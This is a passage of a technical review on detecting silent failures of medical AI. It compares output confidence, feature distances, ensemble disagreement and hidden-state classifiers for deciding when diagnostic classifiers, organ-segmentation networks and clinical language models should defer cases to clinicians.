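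If the diagnosis was the same with and without the ruler, the ruler probably hadn't mattered. In some cases the classifier was wrong only when the ruler was there, and in others it was right only when the ruler was there. The ruler could also raise the classifier's confidence to the level it had for an ordinary image. The classifier may have learned to associate certain patterns of light and dark with a diagnosis, and the ruler may have resembled one of those patterns.

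Failure detection counts answers that were right only because of the ruler as correct, so accepting them improves a score's result. When Anthony and Kamnitsas accepted only confident predictions, such answers made up a larger share of the accepted artifact images than of all artifact images. Some of confidence's advantage in the table may therefore come from these answers. At another hospital, where rulers might appear with a different diagnosis, the same answers could be wrong while the model stayed just as confident.

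This experiment relies on the classifier responding to the edited image as it would to a photograph taken without a ruler. The smoothed patch could itself influence the classifier, so some changes attributed to the ruler may come from the editing.

### Applying both scores in turn

Anthony and Kamnitsas then tried three ways of abstaining with VGG16. A confidence threshold alone made the accepted predictions more accurate but hardly changed the proportion of images with artifacts. A distance threshold alone let fewer artifact images through, but the accepted predictions could be less accurate than if the model had never abstained, both on familiar images and on those with artifacts.

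The third method first rejects images that are too far from the training data, then rejects any remaining images on which the model has low confidence. The accepted predictions were more accurate, and artifacts had influenced fewer of them.

Requiring an image to pass both thresholds raises the abstention rate. Each threshold is set from the 75th percentile of the scores on held-out familiar images, so each score alone most likely accepts three-quarters of them. If the two scores are independent, the pair accepts 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. A department with 400 ordinary X-rays a day would then have to review 175 of them, compared with 100 under either score alone. With thresholds that each accept 95%, the pair would send about 39 for review instead of 20.

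The study did not compare the two-stage rule with confidence alone at the same abstention rate. A hospital willing to review 175 X-rays could instead raise its confidence threshold, which might improve accuracy by as much or more. The distance check would still have the advantage of catching predictions that depend on an artifact, which matters if the hospital expects its equipment or habits to change.

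### What the earlier benchmarks tested

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores in 2022, three of which used hidden features. One of these, TrustScore, is the distance to the nearest training case outside the predicted class divided by the distance to the nearest one inside it. If these distances are 6 and 2, the score is 3, which is a reason to trust the model's answer. If they are 60 and 20, the score is still 3, although the case is ten times farther from the training data. TrustScore therefore measures ambiguity between classes in the feature space and can completely miss that a case is unlike the training data.

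The other two were ConfidNet, a second network that uses the classifier's features to estimate the probability the classifier gave to the true class, and DUQ, which measures distances to the center of each class. None of the nine scores beat plain output confidence consistently across the six datasets. TrustScore did well on some datasets but clearly worse than confidence on kidney cells and pneumonia X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the feature space. DUQ requires training the classifier differently, and on retinal photographs that classifier had an AUROC of only 0.73 for the disease, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary one. Its results there are therefore weak evidence of how distance scores would perform with a well-trained model.

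In 2023, Bungert and colleagues added distribution shifts to tests on skin lesions, chest X-rays, cell microscopy and lung nodules. They concluded that no score reliably prevented silent failures, but they didn't test any distance or density scores. The closest method they tested was ConfidNet. On chest X-rays from an unseen hospital, its error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was 22.8%, compared with 23.1% for output confidence. On cell images from new laboratory batches, it was far worse, at 61.9% compared with 32.4%. The best score overall was output confidence averaged over several passes, each with a random part of the network switched off.

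Neither benchmark tested a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbor score under a realistic shift, so such a score might have caught some of the silent failures.

The 2025 comparison by Gutbrod and colleagues did include these scores, on 14 datasets. For detecting unfamiliar images, output confidence averaged only 0.53, against the 0.79 reported earlier for Mahalanobis distance. But the test measured only how well the scores identified images from outside the training data. For example, one classifier used brain MRI to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, and the unfamiliar images included scans of stroke patients. The classifier might still have been right about Alzheimer's disease in many of those scans. Because they didn't count correct and incorrect answers on unfamiliar images, the 0.79 can't be compared with the failure-detection figures above.

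The results behind the average also varied widely. The same Mahalanobis score reached 0.96 on the brain scans, 0.76 on surgical video and 0.63 on tumor slides. The researchers tuned the methods' settings on a sample of the unfamiliar datasets, which a hospital preparing for an unknown change can't do.

Feature-based scores did better than output-based scores on the medical images but worse on everyday photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, so their features form tighter clusters. If so, results on photographs, which make up much of the research on these scores, are a poor guide to which score a hospital should use.

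### Features trained to hide the source

More recently, Tran (2026) tested in *Decodable but Not Accessible* whether eight internal scores, including Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbor and density scores, could tell two skin lesion datasets apart. The familiar images came from ISIC, a public archive of skin images, and the unfamiliar ones from PAD-UFES-20, a collection of smartphone photographs. The scores' average AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.45, below the 0.5 expected by chance, but the test did not measure whether the scores detect wrong diagnoses.

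The figures are probably low because the classifiers had gone through domain-adversarial training, in which one part of the network is trained to identify the source of an image and the rest learns features that make this difficult. The two sources in that training were the same two datasets, so Tran tested the scores on a difference that the training was meant to remove.

The networks' features still contained some information about which dataset an image came from. Tran trained simple classifiers on labeled features from both datasets, and they distinguished the sources with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.81. The distance scores didn't capture this information, and they were lower for the smartphone photographs than for the familiar images, which made the photographs appear more typical. In one group of networks, the median squared Mahalanobis distance was 8.6 for the smartphone photographs and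 13.5 for the familiar images.

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the distance scores averaged 0.83 on the same two datasets. That network had 2,048 features instead of 16 and a different training recipe, so the adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

Developers use this kind of training to make a model work equally well at several sites. If it makes features from different sites look alike, an internal signal may no longer change when images come from another site. That would be harmless if the diagnoses were right but dangerous if they were wrong. Tran's study didn't measure errors, so we can't tell from it which was the case.

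### Heatmaps as error flags

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Grad-CAM, a common method, computes the map from a hidden layer, so it can supply an internal signal that doesn't depend on distance. If the highlighted area for a predicted lung disease lies outside the chest, the prediction might be wrong.

Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea with the two chest X-ray classifiers described earlier, using 303,768 predictions from each. They divided the share of the heat inside the chest by the share of the image the chest fills. If the chest fills 60% of an image and contains 90% of the heat, the result is 1.5. For one classifier, a convolutional network, the typical value was about 1.6 for both correct and wrong flags. A confident false alarm rests on strong evidence for a disease, and that evidence usually lies in the chest too.

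They then combined the heatmap score with two confidence measures in a formula fitted at the training hospital. Adding the heatmap score raised the failure-detection AUROC on flagged findings by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals excluded any gain above 0.011. It lowered the AUROC by 0.023 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. After accounting for confidence, more concentrated heat was associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital, so the formula treated it as a sign of error, but in Hanoi it was associated with fewer errors.

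When the researchers refitted the formula with labeled cases from each hospital, the heatmap score still didn't help with false alarms. It did help with missed findings at Stanford, raising the AUROC by 0.030 for one classifier and 0.052 for the other. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital with labeled local cases would do better to use them to reset the model's cutoffs.

Plain confidence was more useful in Hanoi. There, 57% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. The error rate fell to 42% among the half with the highest confidence and to 50% among the half with the most concentrated heat. An error rate of 42% is still high, and the study didn't include a distance or density score, which might have lowered it.

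### Tests on patient records

Researchers can test whether a detector flags unfamiliar images by showing it a different organ, but there is no obvious equivalent for a table of blood results. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) describes some realistic alternatives, such as testing a model trained on planned admissions with emergency patients, or the reverse, and corrupting some of the values as a faulty sensor or a typing mistake might.

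Results on patient records have been discouraging. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested a wide range of uncertainty scores on clinically realistic groups of unfamiliar patients, and almost none detected those patients convincingly. Systems like COMPOSER may have the same problem because they use the same kind of data, though COMPOSER's method is different. In response, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, propose a series of tests for choosing a detector for each medical dataset, instead of relying on one that worked elsewhere.

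Abstaining based on output scores can also worsen performance on patient records. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained models to identify 25 conditions in intensive care patients from their records, their chest X-rays or both. The models deferred patients whose predictions had high entropy, meaning a predicted risk near 50%. MedFuse, a model that uses both sources, had an AUROC of 0.739 when it answered for everyone and 0.705 when averaged over different abstention rates. AUROC also fell for the other four standard models.

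The researchers attribute this to poor calibration on the rarer outcome, which is usually having the condition. The models were often confident that patients were well when they weren't, so the entropy rule accepted those errors. When they gave rare positive cases more weight in training, MedFuse's AUROC with abstention rose to 0.764, slightly above its 0.742 without abstention. But the gains varied widely between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

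Part of the drop may come from how the AUROC works. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into three risk groups and its estimates are perfectly calibrated.

| Estimated risk | Patients | Patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 |
| 7.5% | 400 | 30 |
| 2% | 500 | 10 |

If the model calls only the first group ill, it makes 80 errors, an error rate of 8%, and its AUROC is 0.84. The first group has the highest entropy, so the model defers it, leaving 40 errors among the other 900 patients. Deferral nearly halves the error rate, to 4.4%, but the AUROC worsens to 0.66 because the deferred group contained the patients who were easiest to identify as ill.

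Both measures are valid, but the model still missed the condition in the 40 remaining patients, so a hospital worried about missed disease has gained nothing for them. Lechuga López and colleagues didn't test an internal signal, and one based on novelty might not have helped because the patients came from the same source as the training data.

### How the type of shift changes the result

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection depends heavily on how the data have changed. Their main classifier sorts fetal ultrasound scans into four standard views (abdomen, brain, femur and thorax). They also trained classifiers on the same scans to identify the scanner, the image type or the mother's weight group. For each kind of classifier, they computed eight uncertainty scores,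 two of them based on feature density.

The scanner classifier's scores were best at detecting scans from another site and scans from African clinics with simpler machines. The view classifier's scores were best, by a wide margin, at detecting other views of the fetus from the original source. Each network had learned features suited to its own task, so the two were sensitive to different changes.

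The ranking changed again when Wong and colleagues used the scores to decide when the view classifier should abstain. Even on scans from the other site and the African clinics, the view classifier's own scores generally gave higher accuracy at a given coverage than the scanner classifier's scores. The scanner classifier could detect that a scan came from a different machine, but the view was often still recognizable. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a score by how well it detects novel scans if the aim is to monitor changes in a hospital's data, and by how well it guides abstention if the aim is to refer doubtful cases to clinicians.

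Even shifts of the same type can give opposite results. Bungert and colleagues tested a network trained to estimate its own confidence on skin images from hospitals it hadn't seen. Its estimates beat every other score on images from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center but did poorly on those from Hospital Clinic Barcelona. On chest X-rays, averaging predictions over passes with parts of the network switched off helped when the images were too bright and hurt when they were too dark. A successful test at one new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a score will work at another.

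### Which errors count

The errors included in a test can also determine which score performs best. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) mixed ordinary photographs with photographs of things that weren't among the classifier's classes. Every answer on the second kind is wrong, as in the last row of the X-ray example, so a score that detects these photographs also detects errors.

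A nearest-neighbor score, which measures distance in a hidden layer, did well in this test. As the model abstained more, the error rate among its remaining answers kept falling. Two scores based on the gap between the raw class scores, before softmax, also worked, but most of the others failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

In a hospital, a model can make errors on diseases it never learned, which an internal signal is better suited to catching, and errors on ambiguous images, which confidence is better suited to catching. An AUROC that pools both kinds of error depends on how many of each the test set includes.

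### Using a distance alone or with confidence

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* gives the broadest comparison of separate and combined scores, with 385 tests, although it uses everyday photographs. Relative Mahalanobis distance matched or beat output confidence at ranking errors in only 15 tests by AUROC, and in the worst case its AUROC was 0.44 lower. SIRC, which combines confidence with the residual described earlier, matched or beat confidence in 215 tests, and its AUROC was at most 0.04 lower. By excess AURC, the distance matched or beat confidence in 34 tests and SIRC did so in 289.

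A combination is most likely to help when confidence alone ranks errors poorly. The paper's method matched or beat confidence in 379 of the 385 tests, but often by very little. In two versions of the same network, it raised the AUROC by 0.42 percentage points in the one whose confidence ranked errors less well and by 0.08 points in the other.

Combining several models brings similarly small gains. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested this on images of the digestive tract, where a change in resolution lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.994 to 0.723. Abstaining based on the entropy of several models' combined predictions gave an area under the accuracy-coverage curve of 0.786 (higher is better), while using one model's confidence gave 0.779. This difference is small compared with the drop in AUROC.

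How the scores are combined also matters. As described earlier, adding a distance to Gogulapati's formula for the chance of error made its ranking worse. In such a formula, a small distance can make up for low confidence, so the model may answer an ambiguous case because it looks typical. The two-stage rule avoids this by requiring a case to pass both thresholds. But it keeps the needless deferrals that either score produces, and on familiar patients, most cases that only the distance score rejects may be ones the model would have got right.

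## Catching failed organ outlines on scans

Most of the models tested so far gave one answer per image, such as mole or no mole. Segmentation software instead outlines an organ or tumor on a scan by labeling every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as inside or outside it. Clinicians use these outlines to measure organs, plan operations and aim radiotherapy. An outline can be right almost everywhere but unusable because it leaves out one lobe of the liver, so a score that works for a diagnosis may not work for an outline.

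### How averaging hides a missing lobe

A segmentation network gives a probability for every voxel. The simplest way to get one score per scan is to average the uncertainty over all voxels. A CT scan with 100 slices of 512 by 512 voxels has about 26 million voxels, most of them far from the organ and easy to label. Much of the uncertainty lies along the organ's edge, where two experts would also draw slightly different lines. In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026) found that uncertainty on MRI scans of the prostate and nearby organs was highest at the borders, even in accurate outlines.

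Suppose a correct liver outline has 200,000 border voxels with an uncertainty of 0.3 each, and almost no uncertainty elsewhere. The average over the scan is 0.0023. If the software also misses 100,000 voxels of the left lobe, with an uncertainty of 0.2 each, the average rises to 0.0031. But a correct outline of a larger liver, with a third more border voxels, has the same average. A threshold low enough to catch the missing lobe would also flag correct outlines of large livers.

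### Comparing several outlines

Another approach is to have several networks outline the same organ and measure how well the outlines overlap. The usual measure is the Dice score. For two outlines $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\mathrm{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where the bars stand for volume. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap.

Suppose four of five networks outline a whole liver and the fifth leaves out an eighth of it. The fifth network's Dice score with each of the others is 2 × 0.875/1.875, or 0.93. Four of the ten pairs include this network, so the average over all pairs, called the pairwise Dice, is 0.973. The ensemble disagreement is 1 minus that, or 0.027. If all five networks leave out the same piece, the disagreement is zero, so this measure misses the failure.

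Dice measures overlap in volume, so it can stay high when an outline is badly wrong in one place. Surface Dice is the share of the two surfaces that lie within a set tolerance of each other, such as 2 mm. For a liver with a volume of 1,500 ml and a surface of 1,000 square centimeters, an outline that is 1 mm too large all the way around has a Dice score of about 0.97 and a surface Dice of 1. An outline that is 4 mm too large over a tenth of the surface has a higher Dice score, 0.99, but a surface Dice of only about 0.9. A clinician would probably accept the first outline and correct the second.

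### A deployed liver model

The most realistic test of these scores comes from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) studied a model the hospital was already using. The model combines the predictions of five networks, each trained on a different part of a set of 2,840 scans, into one outline. Because all five networks already run for every patient, measuring their disagreement adds little computing time.

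Bennett and colleagues used the hospital's routine liver scans from 400 patients to set thresholds and from another 400 for an internal test. The external test used scans from 100 patients at 69 sites in seven countries. These scans came from 31 scanner models, compared with nine in the threshold-setting group.

Routine scans have no reference outline, so readers judged the outlines. For the threshold-setting group, one radiologist counted an outline as a failure if it would need edits on at least 10% of the liver's slices before clinical use. For the two test groups, that radiologist and two other readers rated each outline from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 to 3 meant the outline needed major edits, and it counted as a failure if at least two of the three readers rated it that low. The most common failure was an outline that left out part of an enlarged left lobe. Other failures involved large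 cysts, widespread metastases or a distended stomach.

Bennett and colleagues compared six scores, using Youden's J to set each threshold. Three used only the model's output: plain output confidence, a version with softened probabilities (temperature scaling), and an energy score calculated from the raw class scores. The other three measured disagreement among the five networks voxel by voxel, by pairwise Dice, or by pairwise surface Dice with a 2 mm tolerance. The surface version was new in this study.

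| Score | Internal sensitivity | Internal specificity | Internal AUROC | External sensitivity | External specificity | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Energy | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Voxel disagreement | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
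| Pairwise Dice | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Surface disagreement caught all 13 failures in the internal test. It also flagged 12% of the 387 acceptable outlines, or about 46, so clinicians would have had to review about 59 scans (15% of the total) to find the 13 failures. Output confidence flagged about 84 scans but caught only seven of the failures.

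The definition of failure probably improved the test results. The single radiologist found failures in 13% of the threshold-setting scans, but the majority vote found them in 3% of the internal test scans. The same radiologist would have failed about 10% of the test scans, so most of the difference comes from the vote. Youden's J for surface disagreement usually falls slightly on new scans, but here it rose from 0.64 to 0.88, perhaps because the vote left mostly obvious failures, which are easier to detect. At a specificity of 88%, a J of 0.64 would mean a sensitivity of 76%, so a hospital that uses the single radiologist's stricter standard can expect to miss some failures.

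### The same thresholds at 69 other sites

On scans from outside the hospital, the fixed thresholds flagged many more acceptable outlines. Specificity fell from 0.88 to 0.77 for surface disagreement and from 0.80 to 0.52 for output confidence. Surface disagreement flagged about 27% of the 100 external scans, compared with 15% of the internal ones. Output confidence flagged about 48% of the external scans but missed three of the five failures. The specificity of ordinary pairwise Dice hardly changed, at 0.76 compared with 0.77, so surface disagreement had almost no advantage left over it.

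The ranking of scans transferred to the external sites much better than the threshold did. Both pairwise scores had an external AUROC that rounds to 1.00. A higher threshold could therefore have caught all five failures with few false flags, but finding it would have required labeled scans from those sites.

Only five external scans had failed outlines, so the perfect sensitivity on those scans is weak evidence. A score that catches 55% of failures would still catch five out of five about 5% of the time. Even catching 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true sensitivity of 79%. The published confidence intervals for these results run from 1.00 to 1.00 only because the method resamples the same scans, which include no missed failures. The specificity figures are more reliable because they rest on 95 acceptable outlines.

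Bennett and colleagues point out that setting a threshold requires examples of failures, which are rare when a model works well. Their radiologist reviewed 400 scans to find 52 failures. After a model update, the hospital may have to repeat the search.

### Distances in a segmentation network

None of the six scores was a feature distance. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had tested feature distances, probably on the same liver CT model, since the numbers of training and test scans match. They also tested three models that outline the liver on MRI scans.

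The features came from the bottleneck, the layer where a segmentation network has compressed the scan most before expanding it into an outline. Even there, one scan produces far more numbers than a classifier's last hidden layer does. For one MRI model, the inverse covariance matrix took 2.6 hours to compute and filled 75 gigabytes, and the resulting Mahalanobis distance did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.48. Principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the training scans vary most, reduced each scan's features to 256 numbers. The AUROC rose to 0.93, and scoring took about three seconds.

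The table shows how well the best version of each score detected failures. A failure here means a Dice score below 0.95 against an expert's outline, or below 0.80 for the first Houston Methodist model.

| Model and test scans | Failures | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbors | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, MD Anderson | 14 of 27 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| MRI, Houston Methodist, first model | 7 of 352 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
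| MRI, Houston Methodist, second model | 349 of 352 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| CT, mostly MD Anderson | 22 of 248 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Distances did much better than output confidence on the scans from Houston Methodist, a different hospital, and slightly worse on the other two sets. The AUROC in the third row is less impressive than it looks because only three of the 352 outlines counted as acceptable, so it depends on how those three ranked. Woodland and colleagues also chose the number of features and neighbors by their results on the test scans, which makes all the distance figures optimistic.

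On the CT model, no distance detected failures better than plain confidence. This gives no reason to expect that a distance would have done better than surface disagreement in the later study, though it doesn't prove that one would have done worse, because the two studies defined failure differently.

In the MD Anderson MRI set, one patient with a large liver tumor contributed six scans, all with unusually high distance scores. The quality of the six outlines varied widely, so the scores reflected the patient's unusual anatomy more than the quality of the outlines.

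### Lung lesions in COVID-19

González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*, found the same strength and weakness. They trained a network on 160 chest CT scans to outline lung damage from COVID-19. This damage can appear in scattered patches, so even a radiologist may not immediately notice a wrong outline. The software computes a Mahalanobis distance for each block of the scan and averages the results.

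On 70 scans from two outside collections, the distance had an AUROC of 0.96 for telling them apart from familiar scans, compared with 0.61 for output confidence. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the training scans, 4% of the outside scans passed on distance and 84% passed on confidence. Of the three best scores, only the distance flagged every outside scan with a bad outline (a Dice score below 0.6). However, it flagged many outside scans with good outlines and missed bad outlines on familiar scans, some of which had very small lesions.

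The distance did not separate harmful differences from harmless ones. González and colleagues added 100 scans from their own hospital, and the network did much worse on patients with other lung diseases than on those with COVID-19. Yet the distance flagged 86% of the COVID-19 patients and 82% of the others.

The results also show that a threshold set on training scans can reject more familiar scans than intended. The published error rates imply that the threshold rejected about 14% of familiar test scans instead of the intended 5%. On a network with a different design, a threshold set the same way caught every outside scan but rejected about 74% of the familiar ones.

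### Distance and disagreement on the same scans

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* compares the two approaches. The researchers trained 25 networks for each dataset and tested each score on held-out scans. In most cases, these included scans from other hospitals, other scanner makers or a different mix of patients. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, with risk defined as 1 minus the Dice score. Lower is better, and an area 0.10 lower means accepted outlines had a Dice score 0.10 higher on average across all thresholds.

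| Score | Brain tumor | COVID-19 lesions | Heart | Kidney tumor | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Dice, five networks | 0.105 | 0.240 | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.230 |
| Average uncertainty, five networks | 0.166 | 0.331 | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.234 |
| Average uncertainty, one network | 0.201 | 0.365 | 0.148 | 0.161 | 0.273 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one network | 0.153 | 0.285 | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.337 |

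Pairwise Dice was best at detecting bad outlines on all five datasets. The Mahalanobis distance ranked first on most datasets at detecting unfamiliar scans, but at detecting bad outlines it beat one network's average uncertainty on just three. Those three included the COVID-19 scans, which came from the same public collections that González and colleagues used.

Part of the advantage of pairwise Dice comes from the ensemble, which draws slightly better outlines. The first two rows use the same five networks and differ only in how they produce the score, so comparing them removes this effect. Replacing average uncertainty with pairwise Dice lowered the figure by 0.091 on COVID-19 lesions but by only 0.004 on the prostate.

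A hospital with only one network can get much of the benefit of using five by running it five or ten times, with random parts switched off each time, and comparing the outlines. With this method, pairwise Dice scored 0.251 on COVID-19 lesions and 0.089 on kidney tumors, close to the results with five networks.

The benchmark also includes other ways to turn one network's voxel scores into a scan score. One leaves out a band around the organ's edge. Another uses the least certain small block of voxels, so that averaging doesn't hide a local failure. On brain tumors, these lowered the figure from 0.201 to 0.156 and 0.164 respectively, but on COVID-19 lesions the block method was worse than the plain average.

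A third method trains a small model to predict the Dice score from five simple features, including the organ's size, the number of separate pieces in the outline and the average confidence at its edge. The method scored 0.123 on brain tumors and 0.272 on COVID-19 lesions. On the prostate, which had only 26 training scans, it scored 0.388, far worse than the plain average.

### When there is only one network or one outline

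Many hospitals can't run several networks and compare their outlines. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) describes a way to get different outlines of a brain tumor from a single network. The method replaces some statistics of a scan's hidden features, which carry information about image style, with those of training scans and measures how much the outline changes. An outline that depends on image style may be wrong on scans from another hospital. The method and ordinary voxel uncertainty caught different failures, and averaging the ranks of the two scores worked best among the scores that need only one network. Training the network to ignore such style changes didn't improve its outlines and weakened the warning signal.

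If the software is closed, a hospital may have only the scan and the finished outline. For this case, Joham and colleagues designed the two distances described earlier, one based on image features of the outlined region and the other on the outline's shape. On prostate scans, neither distance ranked cases within each hospital significantly better or worse than ensemble disagreement did. On scans of the hippocampus, a small brain structure, ensemble disagreement did slightly better.

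These distances probably work better than bottleneck distances because the reference cases have correct outlines. A large distance then suggests an implausible outline, even if the scan looks ordinary. Joham and colleagues caution that this may work less well for tumors, which lack a consistent shape.

Unfamiliar scans in the prostate data did not always have bad outlines. Three of the outside hospitals scanned patients with a coil placed in the rectum, which the training hospital did not use. The average Dice scores at those three hospitals were 0.89, 0.63 and 0.18. A score that only detects the coil would flag patients at all three, including the one where the outlines were good on average.

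Ranking patients from all hospitals together can hide this problem. A score that ranks a difficult hospital's patients last looks good even if it doesn't separate good outlines from bad ones within that hospital. In the pooled prostate ranking, the shape distance had a much lower excess AURC than the image-based distance (0.014 versus 0.038). Within hospitals, the two were nearly equal (0.028 and 0.030).

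### Mistakes that all the networks share

Disagreement among the networks can't reveal a mistake that they all make. In one kidney scan from the benchmark, all five networks marked tissue outside the kidneys as kidney, and their close agreement made the outline look reliable. By contrast, the coil in the prostate scans made the networks' outlines unstable, so disagreement often revealed those failures.

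Shared mistakes are more likely when the networks have learned from the same few examples. In *AdaSwitch3D*, Alalwany and Alsharif (2026) adapted two networks to outline breast tumors at a new hospital. Both started from the same trained network and learned from the same five labeled local scans. The researchers computed a review score from the two networks' predictions and set its threshold to refer 20% of scans. Over five repetitions with different random choices of scans, the threshold referred 24% to 56% of scans and caught 22% to 72% of the worst outlines. The outlines were poor overall, with an average Dice score of 0.38, so these results are weak evidence about a model that usually works. But they show that comparing two networks is not enough to make a referral rule reliable.

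Ensemble disagreement has better support than feature distance for finding bad outlines, especially for large organs that the model usually outlines well. Feature distance has better support for catching scans that the software should never have received. When González and colleagues ran their lung model on CT scans of the colon, feature distance flagged all of them, while output confidence accepted 81%. The Houston Methodist results suggest that feature distance is also worth testing when a single network moves to a new hospital.

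Adding a distance score may not solve the problem of shared mistakes. The kidney scans came from the same source as the training data, so there was little novelty to detect, and the distance score did much worse on them than disagreement did.

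## Hidden-state signals in clinical language models

The software described so far mostly chooses from a fixed list of labels, even when it labels every voxel of a scan. A language model can do this too, for example by sorting radiology reports into "stenosis" and "no stenosis". But it can also write free-text answers, which have no single class probability to put a threshold on.

### One answer, many wordings

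A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every token it could write next. The token probability, averaged over an answer, is the nearest equivalent of a classifier's output confidence, but it depends on the wording as well as the meaning. Suppose a model gives "heart attack" a probability of 50% and "myocardial infarction" 45%. If it writes "heart attack", that answer has a probability of only 50%, although the two terms for the same diagnosis have a combined probability of 95%.

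Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. Even a closed product can provide it, but it is often too high. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits on brain MRI questions in which the average stated confidence on wrong answers was 82% to 97%. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of the medical model MedGemma was close to useless for choosing which pathology images to refer.

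Disagreement between repeated answers avoids the wording problem. The software asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. It then computes the entropy of the groups, where $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$:

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

If seven of ten answers name one drug and three name another, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten name the same drug, the entropy is 0, even if the drug is wrong. Grouping the answers by meaning requires another model, and *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) warns that the usual one was trained on general text and may not recognize medical synonyms. If it treats "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as different answers, the entropy rises even though the answers agree.

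These scores all come from the model's output. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one token, so it corresponds to the hidden features of an image classifier.

### Training a classifier on hidden states

One internal signal comes from a small classifier, often called a probe, that estimates from a hidden state whether the answer is right. To build it, a developer runs the language model on a set of questions, saves the hidden state at a chosen token, and has someone grade each answer. Logistic regression then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ for

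$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state. If $w\cdot h+b$ is 1.4 for a new question, the estimated chance of a right answer is 80%.

The classifier's training set must include both right and wrong answers, whereas a Mahalanobis distance can be fitted without knowing which predictions were wrong. Because the classifier learns directly from errors, it could also catch some on familiar questions.

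How well a hidden state predicts errors depends on which token it is taken from. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two positions on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The hidden state at the end of the question predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.83 at the end of the written answer. About 0.12 of the 0.83 came from additional training that made the language model's hidden states more informative about its errors.

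In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) start from a target error rate. They choose the threshold that lets the model answer the most calibration questions while keeping the observed error rate at or below the target. Unlike the methods described earlier, this rule does not account for chance variation in a small sample.

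Alkiek and colleagues instead weigh wrong answers against time and deferrals, and consider only cutoffs between 30% and 70% for the estimated chance that an answer is right. But for a hospital that considers one error as bad as 50 reviews, the cost rule would set the cutoff at 98%.

### Distance from validated questions

The other internal signal is the distance between a new question and questions the model has already answered correctly. Clinicians first check a set of the model's answers and keep the questions it answered correctly. The software turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers, for example by averaging the model's hidden states over the question's tokens. It then measures the distance from a new question to its nearest stored neighbors and abstains if that distance exceeds a threshold, such as the 95th percentile of the distances for correctly answered questions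 held out from the stored set. This method doesn't require examples of wrong answers.

A short distance between embeddings doesn't guarantee that the old answer still applies. A long note about a patient with knee pain may have nearly the same embedding whether or not it mentions kidney failure, but that one detail can decide whether ibuprofen is safe. No published study seems to have tested a distance threshold on medical questions, so the evidence below concerns classifiers trained on hidden states.

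### Guided deferral on spine reports

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that defers uncertain cases to a person and gives that person some help. It reads MRI reports of the lower spine and decides whether each of three kinds of narrowing is present at each of six levels. The 100 reports produced 1,800 yes-or-no findings, about 95% of them negative.

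The system uses a language model with 13 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on filtered answers from a 70-billion-parameter version. The model writes a probability that the narrowing is present. A separate classifier averages the final layer's hidden states over the written answer and computes its own probability from the resulting 5,120 numbers. The system can use either probability or their average, and it defers the findings closest to 50%. If the model writes 60% and the classifier gives 20%, the average is 40%, so the finding would rank high for deferral.

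| Source of the probability | F1 | Area under the accuracy-rejection curve |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.88 | 0.988 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.93 | 0.997 |
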